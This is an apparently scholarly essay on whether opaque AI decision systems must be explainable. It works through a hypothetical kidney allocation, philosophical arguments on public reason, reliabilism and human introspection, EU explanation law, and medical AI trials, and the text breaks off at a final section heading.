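Several of these versions draw on public reason, an idea the political philosopher John Rawls made prominent. It requires those who exercise power to justify it with reasons that the people subject to it can accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applied the idea to automated decisions, as a way to settle which principles an organisation may appeal to when defending its system's outputs.

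In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure proposed writing this idea into law. Any organisation that automates decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities would have to show that it can explain and justify them. Maclure argues that the reasons for such decisions must be public so that people can scrutinise them, and that nobody can translate a section of a neural network's code into a justification in ordinary language. On this view, an accurate decision is not enough, and Ben could still have a complaint against the hospital even if he accepted that the ranking was correct.

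Maclure rejects the common defence of machines that human minds are just as opaque, because it compares one brain with one network and overlooks the institutions in which people reason. Nobody can read a judge's neurons, but a judge hears both sides and publishes reasons, and a higher court can overturn the result. Similarly, a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. may not know why she favoured Anna, but her hospital can require her to write down a reason, and can then check it against the policy and hear Ben's complaint.

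A hospital could put a machine's rankings through the same procedure. Maclure accepts this, and thinks institutional remedies are often more trustworthy than technical ones. His position seems to allow opaque computation as long as people answer for the result with their own reasons. A committee that approved every ranking within a minute would not meet that condition. It would have to be willing to reject a ranking, and if it could not follow the system, it would have little except the charts on which to base its judgement.

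John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), extends the worry to government as a whole. Algocracy is a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. Danaher distinguishes the concern that officials gather data in secret from the concern that nobody can understand the basis of their decisions. His argument has two premises:

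1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's opportunities for both.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He models it on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund argued that even if some group reliably made better decisions than everyone else, it would lack legitimate authority over people who could not follow its reasons.

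Danaher illustrates premise 2 with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side, and workers need the algorithm to plot a route to them. The workers know that the point is to save space, but none of them could keep track of the arrangement. This does little harm in a warehouse, but Danaher fears that public bodies will likewise adopt one useful system after another until nobody understands how they work together. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, he thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just know its purpose. He does not ask that they know every detail.

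Premise 1 is hard to accept if it covers every stage of a public decision. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads officials to violate people's rights or their own duties to the public. Suppose a tax office uses an opaque model to choose whom to audit. If an inspector must then prove any debt from the taxpayer's own records, an honest taxpayer loses some time but can contest every figure. If the model's output fixes the debt, the same opacity leaves her with nothing to contest.

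Danaher considers the loss of comprehension a serious drawback of such systems, but he weighs it against their benefits and does not recommend dismantling them. They can find tax evaders whom understaffed agencies would miss, and they might be less biased than officials.

### What people need explanations for

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) starts from what people cannot do without explanations. Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools in 2009 and introduced a model called IMPACT to score teachers, partly to decide whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the scores. After some of her colleagues lost their jobs, Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

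Vredenburgh argues that people in this position cannot make an effective case for better rules, plan their lives to meet the existing ones, or get mistakes corrected. She calls these abilities informed self-advocacy. They matter most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts and welfare offices. She holds that such an interest grounds a right only if it is weighty and under threat, the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and the burden of the right is tolerable.

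The right she defends is usually not a right to motivating reasons. An institution would have to state its general rules and the main reasons for them, tell people what tends to lead to success under those rules, and provide free experts to help. One of her examples is an Australian government program that searched for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose that a fruit picker earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other 13. Her income for the year was 26,000 dollars, and

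26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000.

The program would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and might demand that she repay her benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of how the program had handled their own case.

The example supports Vredenburgh's point about motives, but its averaging rule can be stated in one sentence. For a neural network, she suggests building a simpler model that imitates the complex one, and she concedes that some imitations will be inaccurate. If the stakes are high and the institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, she would rule out a procedure that gives them no chance to understand how to comply. If it is distributing benefits, she would accept a rougher explanation. A kidney is hard to classify this way, because Ben is not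 entitled to this particular kidney, but he is presumably entitled to fair consideration and may die without it.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that cases in which only an explanation would secure something important are too rare to support a general right to one. One of Vredenburgh's own cases helps to test this. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a number of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 that involved personality tests, and every employer turned him down. He never received an explanation, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and this was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh answers that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not see what such evidence meant. That is a good reason to give people expert help, which she also proposes, but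 less clearly a reason to give them explanations, because an expert who could compare thousands of applicants' results might detect discrimination without an explanation of any one rejection.

Explanations can also matter before anyone has made a decision. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines that all applications for government jobs go through a program called GOV-1. It selects candidates at least as well as any human or other machine, the public trusts it, and rejected applicants can demand another review. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government career therefore cannot tell whether to take an extra mathematics course, go abroad for a year or keep her role in the student union. She also cannot work out how much time with family and friends she would have to give up for the career. Vaassen concludes that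 opacity can reduce people's control over their own lives even when every decision is reliable and fair.

This argument requires only limited transparency. On Vaassen's account, a person understands an outcome to the extent that she knows what caused it and how changes in the causes would change it. The student needs to know which qualifications make a large difference for most applicants, but she doesn't need to know the weights inside the program. Researchers could find out which qualifications matter by varying the answers on the questionnaire and recording the results. Such tests can mislead, and the smallest change that would alter the result may not be the easiest one for a given person to make. Some mortgage applicants might find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move house, and others the reverse.

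Ben has a weaker claim to an explanation on grounds of autonomy than the student does, because he cannot change his age or tissue type. He would still want to know whether losing weight would move him up the list.

Publishing what a program rewards may also make its criteria less reliable. If GOV-1 favoured members of the student union only because they had tended to be good organisers, ambitious students would join to raise their scores, and membership would become a much weaker sign of organising ability. Vredenburgh would instead tell people what causes the results the institution wants, which here might be practice at organising, so that those who follow the advice become better candidates.

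People can plan around a rule only if it stays the same for long enough. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compare this with the principle that judges should follow precedent. Precedent lets people write contracts knowing how courts will enforce them, though an engineer may find it strange that courts bind themselves to old decisions they could improve on. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want algorithms that take over social roles like the judge's to be predictable as well as transparent. A transparent process can still be unpredictable, as in a lottery, where everyone understands the rules but nobody can predict who will win.

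"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the case for transparency with an imaginary bank that uses a program to assess mortgage applications. The program never receives applicants' race, yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test with ten real applicants whom a panel of people considered equally qualified, the program accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If it is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, an auditor might discover that it uses the past addresses of applicants from very poor areas. The test can reveal the problem without any knowledge of how the program works, but the bank needs that knowledge to find the cause and remove it.

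### Medicine and the kidney ranking

Michael Da Silva, a legal philosopher, accepts that public reason applies to medicine but denies that it requires explainable AI there. He argues that requiring a health service to know how a tool reaches its outputs would be too strict. Doctors have long prescribed lithium without knowing precisely how it works, and few people would want to ban it for that reason. If the health service instead needs good public reasons for allowing the tool, an opaque tool can meet the requirement. Regulators can take such reasons from clinical trials, safety reviews and studies of cost, and citizens can challenge them, even if nobody can explain the tool's inner workings.

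Da Silva applies the same reasoning to informed consent. Many legal systems require doctors to describe a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives, but not how it works. He thinks doctors should probably tell patients that a tool is opaque, as they should with a new drug that nobody fully understands. He would strengthen weak regulation, for example with regular outside audits after a tool goes on sale. His defence covers at least the lower-risk tools that have passed rigorous tests.

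*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI systems must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time.

The comparison with lithium is convincing for treatments but weaker for allocating the kidney. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium wants to know whether it will help the patient, and trials can provide good evidence of that. The hospital must also decide how much Ben's longer wait should count against Anna's closer match, and no trial can settle that. Da Silva argues that opaque systems can be acceptable in rationing too. He relies on a common standard for fair rationing, which requires decisions to be public, to rest on relevant reasons that the people concerned can be expected to accept, and to be open to appeal, with regulations to guarantee this. Whether a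 system can meet that standard seems to depend on which part of the decision is opaque.

Suppose that the opaque model only predicts how many years the kidney would last, giving 14 for Anna and 9 for Ben. A published rule then awards one point for each predicted year and one for each year of waiting:

Anna: 14 + 2 = 16

Ben: 9 + 6 = 15

Anna comes first by a point. If a year of waiting earned one and a half points, Ben would win by 18 to 17. Ben can therefore argue that the hospital has set the value of waiting too low, without knowing how the model arrived at 14 and 9. He would still have to rely on tests of the predictions, including for bias against poor districts. But if a single model ranked patients directly from their records, the value of waiting would be somewhere in its weights, and the hospital could not tell Ben what it was. Then Maclure's complaint seems right, however many lives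 the system saves.

### What European law requires

European law already gives people a limited right to explanations. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and a court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

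The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it. MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings* (2025) that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" it used so that people can tell which of their data went into the decision. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

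Under the Court's judgment (2025), it may be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what Vaassen asks for and much less demanding than following the computation. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A company that could not work out how different data would change its own model's result would seem unable to comply.

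The regulation's special rules on automated decisions apply only when the processing is solely automated, so a company might hope to avoid them by having an employee approve each result. An earlier ruling from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, makes this harder. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, doctors' signatures might not exempt a hospital from the rules if the doctors almost always followed the ranking.

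Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to have certain decisions explained, even when they are not fully automated. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in credit, hiring and public benefits. If a decision relies on a covered system and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can require the organisation that used the system to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

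Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Article 86 depends on those rules to determine which systems count as high-risk, so anyone relying on it would need to check the Act's current dates.

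## The view that a well-tested system can be judged by its results

People can decide whether to trust a decision by asking for an explanation or by checking how often similar decisions have turned out well. Some philosophers think that checking the results is enough. On their view, the hospital may use the kidney system without following its computation if the system has a good enough record, and people could die if the hospital insisted on explanations and so chose a less accurate system.

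### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that much of medicine is like this, and that theories of how a disease or treatment works are often less trustworthy than trials. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates than the others.

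In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) quotes London's conclusion that putting explainability ahead of accuracy is "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". A less accurate system would miss some diseases and send some healthy people for needless tests.

London's examples are good evidence for the value of trials, in which researchers treat some people and not others and compare the outcomes. A test on old medical records is weaker evidence, because nobody acted on the system's predictions. His argument therefore gives more support to a system that has done well in a trial than to one that has only scored well on stored data.

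### Computational reliabilism

London's argument depends on an account of when a good record justifies a belief. Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if nobody can follow the process. Goldman compared a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine with an equally good cup that a bad machine produced by luck. The owner of the reliable machine is more likely to get another good cup tomorrow.

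Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. If a researcher believes something because a reliable simulation produced it, the belief is justified, although the researcher could never survey all the steps. Goldman's original version does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that researchers who call a method reliable must be able to give reasons for thinking so. They describe four sources of such reasons:

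- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they all give the same result.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that have worked or failed in earlier projects carry that record with them.
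- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists assess the assumptions and say what range of results would be plausible.

Durán and Formanek usually give more weight to verification and validation than to expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. Climate science is an exception because data for validation are scarce. Durán and Formanek do not offer a way to measure how much reliability each source adds.

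Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other treated the population as large groups linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second predicted that 5–10% more people would be affected. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as a good reason to believe the timing. But both simulations used the same initial conditions, so their agreement could not have revealed a mistake in those conditions.

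A sceptic can also ask why anyone should trust the tests. Durán and Formanek accept that the methods that establish reliability must themselves be reliable, and admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply in effect that explanations face the same problem. If a second program explains the kidney system by highlighting the facts that mattered most, the doctors need a reason to believe the second program, which may be equally opaque.

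Durán and Jongsma extend computational reliabilism to medicine with the example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, but a high test score is not enough to show that it is. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test but would still fail the reliabilist's standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

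### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that people can benefit from a system they cannot follow. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

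*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists using the AI system detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. The system also reduced the radiologists' reading work by about 44%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

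To calculate the detection rates, the researchers had to count the cancers that screening missed. These "interval cancers" come to light between one screening and the next. For every 1,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found 6.4 cancers at screening and another 1.55 appeared later, so the share found at screening was

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 0.805.

In the other group, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and a method would also score higher if the extra tumours it found would never have harmed anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* says the benefit is probably real, since most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

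The women did not need anyone to know how the system calculated its scores. However, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and could judge whether a marked area resembled a tumour. The trial tested radiologists working with the system, so it does not show how well the system would do alone.

### Trusting experts and knowing a system's habits

People routinely rely on experts' reasoning that they cannot follow. One example in *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) is families who decide whether to flee a hurricane based on what meteorologists tell them. A patient who wanted to follow all of a doctor's reasoning would need something like the doctor's training. Ross argues that deferring to experts is reasonable and ethical, even when lives are at stake, and that it could be a model for using opaque AI. She thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust. If so,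 other evidence of trustworthiness might serve equally well.

The comparison explains why Anna and Ben do not need to follow the ranking themselves. But other meteorologists can examine the reasoning behind a forecast and point out a mistake before the storm arrives. Nobody, including the engineers who built it, can examine the kidney system's reasoning this way, so the hospital has to rely more on tests and past results.

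A skilled user might make up for part of this loss. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) compare such a user to an animal handler, who learns from subtle cues what an animal is about to do and when it is nearing its limits. They write mainly about soldiers, and would leave an opaque system off unless it clearly improves results or saves effort. They also treat judgement as a resource that runs out. A commander facing attacks on several fronts should consider handing some tasks to an opaque system if she would otherwise be too exhausted to make her remaining decisions well, but they think she has delegated too much if she ends the day with plenty of judgement left.

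Handlers can develop good intuitions because they soon find out whether they read the animal correctly. The hospital's doctors might wait ten years to learn how long Anna's kidney lasted, and they would never learn how Ben would have done with it. They could become confident in their feel for the system without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Wood and Rebera propose adding practical judgement to technical and institutional safeguards. A hospital that relied on that judgement would still need to test whether patients did better when doctors overruled the system.

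### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the hospital tests its system on 300 cases and finds no serious failures. If the system really failed in 1% of cases, it would have a 99% chance of passing each test, and its chance of passing all 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. A clean record in 300 tests is therefore decent evidence against failure rates above 1%, but not against rates below that. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. The true rate could be zero. It could also be close to 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million decisions. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the hospital would need three million tests without a failure.

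The upper limit on the failure rate is higher for unusual patients. If the system passed 10,000 tests, the overall limit would be 0.03%. But if only 30 of those tests involved people with a rare blood disorder, the limit for them would be about 10%. A patient with the disorder would have much weaker grounds for trusting the system than the overall figure suggests.

Understanding a system helps with cases that nobody has tested. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can work out whether it will hold a lorry heavier than any that has crossed it. Similarly, someone who knew the kidney system's rule could work out how it would rank a patient unlike any in the tests. A hospital that has only test results must assume that new cases will resemble the old ones.

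The rule of three depends on that assumption too, since it requires tests that are independent of one another and representative of future cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, in which the system found more cancers than the first human reader. When the system then ran on new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, the data had shifted enough that its threshold needed resetting.

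In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a program that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may go on sending people who live nearby for unnecessary surgery. Aspirin, by contrast, works the same way every year. Continued testing may miss the program's error, because a patient who recovers from a needless operation looks just like one whom the operation saved. Véliz and her co-authors think that only randomised trials would expose it.

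In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply to such worries that reliabilism allows for degrees of trust, and that researchers can add further evidence, such as a measure of the uncertainty of each result. This makes the view more plausible, but it also means that "well tested" has to refer to a particular use at a particular time.

### Accurate advice and worse decisions

A more accurate system can still lead to worse decisions if people use its advice badly. Suppose that a diagnostic system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor working alone is right in 850. When they work together, the doctor wrongly overrules 120 of the system's correct answers and catches only 30 of its 100 mistakes. The number of correct decisions is then

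900 − 120 + 30 = 810,

which is fewer than either would have got right alone. Buijsman argues that opacity makes this more likely, because people who cannot see the grounds for advice have trouble telling when to follow it, and he cites experiments in which people trusted accurate systems too little or too much. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, similarly argue that patients may sometimes do better when doctors use a less accurate system that they can interpret. London had called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and they suggest that the charge could apply equally well to a preference for accurate black boxes.

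A reliabilist can accept all this and conclude that hospitals should test the doctor and the system together, as the Swedish researchers did. Durán and Jongsma also want doctors to learn to judge whether a system's outputs are reasonable, and to notice when their own skills are declining. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results in practice despite these problems, nobody can object to it on the basis of results. The remaining objection is that people are owed reasons.

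Buijsman proposes giving opaque systems roles in which nobody has to decide whether to believe them. At one health insurer, a program automatically pays claims that score high enough and passes the rest to employees, who decide without any advice from it. Anyone whose claim is refused can then get reasons from a person. This works because paying a valid claim takes nothing from other customers, so it would not work for the kidney, where approving Anna means refusing Ben.

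### When people disagree about what counts as an error

Every test needs a standard for telling right answers from wrong ones. A laboratory can check a tumour diagnosis by examining the tissue, and people with very different moral views will accept the result. No examination of Anna and Ben could establish in the same way who should have had the kidney.

Suppose the system always favours the patient in whom the kidney will last longer, and that in 70 of 100 test cases this patient has also waited longer. The system is right every time if judged by kidney survival, but only 70% of the time if judged by waiting time. Further tests would make both scores more precise without showing which one the hospital should use. The hospital could instead compare the rankings with past decisions by its own surgeons, but then it would be measuring agreement with the surgeons, including any prejudices they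 had.

The same problem can arise when a prediction is accurate. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that detects which premature babies are at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. If the program correctly gives each of 100 babies a 20% risk, treating them all exposes about 80 to drugs they did not need, while waiting delays treatment for about 20. Tests can confirm the 20% figure, but they cannot determine which policy is better. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that a reliable result can justify a doctor's belief without justifying what the doctor does next.

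In other cases, the moral judgement is hidden inside the output. Véliz and her co-authors point out that a program's recommendation of chemotherapy may rest on an assumption about how much pain a longer life is worth. Durán and Jongsma want such programs to list several suitable treatments, with their risks, so that patients can choose by their own values. That would help a lot, but a patient might never learn of a treatment the program left off the list.

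Testing can still catch moral errors that everyone recognises. The hospital could change only the postcode in each patient's record and see whether the ranking changed. If it did, people who disagree about waiting times could agree that something was wrong. But a system that passed this test might still give far too little weight to Ben's six years of waiting. The hospital has to decide how much those years should count before it can test whether the system counts them correctly. Maclure's demand for public reasons applies to that decision however good the system's record is.

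## The view that human minds are just as opaque

Before the hospital bought its system, a surgeon chose between patients like Anna and Ben. Nobody could trace her choice through the billions of neurons in her brain, but the hospital accepted it if she could give sensible reasons. Some philosophers conclude that a machine that can give equally good reasons is no more opaque than she is, and that demanding more of it is a double standard.

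### The double standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, gave the argument its best-known form. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot reveal the mental processes behind their decisions. They can only give reasons, which are sometimes wrong.
2. Such reasons are normally good enough, even from judges and officials.
3. Opaque computer systems can supply explanations of the same kind, and about as accurate.
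4. So, unless some other difference matters, nobody should demand more than this from a machine.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations, but they object to the idea that a good explanation must expose a system's inner workings. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to use AI in decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain those decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that doctors and judges could not pass the same test.

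Zerilli and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several levels at which people explain behaviour. If we say that Mary stayed at home on Saturday night because she had overspent the week before and was saving for a house, we explain her behaviour by her beliefs and desires, which Dennett called taking the *intentional stance*. A *design* explanation would describe how the parts of her brain work together, and a *physical* one would describe the molecules. Neither would help a friend who wondered why she hadn't come out. Zerilli and colleagues think that a judge's reasons for a sentence belong on the same level as Mary's, and that a machine's should too. For example, a car insurer's program could show a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

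The argument also depends on an unflattering picture of judges. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, because only the trial judge watched the witness speak. A judge may also decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it. Maclure answered that institutions make up for the opacity of individuals by requiring reasons and hearing appeals. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this always works, since people can be satisfied with very poor reasons. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person gave a reason, even an empty one such as having to make copies.

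Few people complain that human decisions are obscure. One possible reason is that people wrongly believe they understand how others decide, as Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest in research described by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society.

### How well people know their own reasons

Much of the evidence for the first premise goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

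In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the words had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had.

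Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by guessing the most plausible cause, based on what would normally make someone act that way. The guess will be right whenever the real cause is an obvious one, so on this theory many explanations can be accurate.

The experiments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The students' reasons may also have been partly true. If 10% would have given the expected answer anyway and 20% did so after learning the pairs, about half of those who gave it would have done so without the pairs, and some may really have said Tide because of their mothers. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that the review of earlier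 research was selective and that participants' sense of what the experimenters expected could explain the data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that the stockings study tests whether people know what caused their decision process, which is different from knowing the process itself.

Newer experiments are more favourable to introspection. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared how much weight people said they gave to each feature of the options with the weights that best fitted their actual choices. The average correlation was between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the study, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the whole method they had used, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Choosing between Anna and Ben is this type of decision, because it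 involves weighing tissue match against waiting time and age. A surgeon at 3 a.m. might know herself less well than a volunteer in a controlled experiment, but these results count against the claim that she merely invents her reasons.

### Moral verdicts and the reasons for them

The reasons people give for moral judgements could be less reliable than those they give for ordinary choices. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach a moral verdict first and construct the reasoning afterwards. In an interview with Sommers (2005), he described people who ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, which he calls moral dumbfounding. Some were flustered, while others calmly said that it was just wrong and they couldn't explain why.

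An experiment in Sweden shows how easily people can produce moral reasons on demand. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg approached people walking in a park, and 160 agreed to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general moral principles, and the others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

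The researchers used a magician's trick clipboard. When participants turned over the first page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the board and exposed reversed versions underneath, while the ratings stayed in place. Someone who had given an 8 to *forbidding* surveillance now seemed to have given an 8 to *permitting* it. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed.

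Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, judged from transcripts which side each person was arguing for. They unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Strong opinions only partly protected participants, since nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9.

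This is good evidence that a fluent moral argument need not come from the process that produced the verdict. It does not show that people were wrong about their reasons when nobody had tampered with the survey. Hall and colleagues point out that it also fits awkwardly with Haidt's theory, because if gut feelings settle moral questions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. They also suggest, more charitably, that people may be more open to the other side of a difficult question than their ratings imply.

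In the kidney case, the result means the hospital should not treat the surgeon's written reason as proof of her motive, but it can still check that reason against the charts and its own policy.

### Reasons as commitments

Suppose the surgeon really favoured Anna because Anna reminded her of her sister, but sincerely tells the hospital that the tissue match decided it. Her report is false, but according to Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, it may still help her colleagues predict her future decisions, because people who give a reason tend to make themselves live up to it. If a less likeable patient has the better match next month, she will feel bound by what she said to choose that patient, and her colleagues will object if she doesn't. Peters calls this the *regulative* function of giving reasons.

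Peters finds support in the choice blindness experiments. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the other picture and asked them to explain their choice. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of these swaps went unnoticed at the time. In later studies that Peters describes, people who chose again between the same two faces kept picking the one they had mistakenly defended as their choice. Another study reversed people's ratings of political statements, and the new attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for them.

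The explanation programs that Peters has in mind, by contrast, are separate programs that observe an opaque model and infer a simple account of its outputs, without affecting the model. For example, a system that predicts which prisoners will reoffend might rely on ethnicity, but because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation program reports that age was decisive. That report will remain false until a programmer notices. A parole officer who gave the same false explanation of their own decisions would have some tendency to start using age. Engineers could force the model to match its explanation, but Peters thinks this would usually defeat the purpose, because a model that followed a simple rule would lose the accuracy that made people want a complex one.

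He adds that a person's unexplained hunches can have respectable origins. A doctor may have learned a rule through study, practised it until it became automatic and then forgotten the reasons for it. He acknowledges that prejudices can become automatic in the same way.

Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent than machine decisions, and he notes that weakness of will can stop people from acting on their reasons. Part of his case is doubtful. He argues that people mostly live up to their stated reasons, since others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But a rejected job applicant rarely sees the other applications, so a recruiter could be inconsistent for years without anyone complaining. The experiments are better evidence, although they concern faces and political statements rather than professional decisions. Peters knew of no study that had directly compared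 how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

The commitment also does little for Ben. If the surgeon passed him over because Anna resembled the surgeon's sister, deciding consistently next month will not undo that.

### The case for asking more of machines

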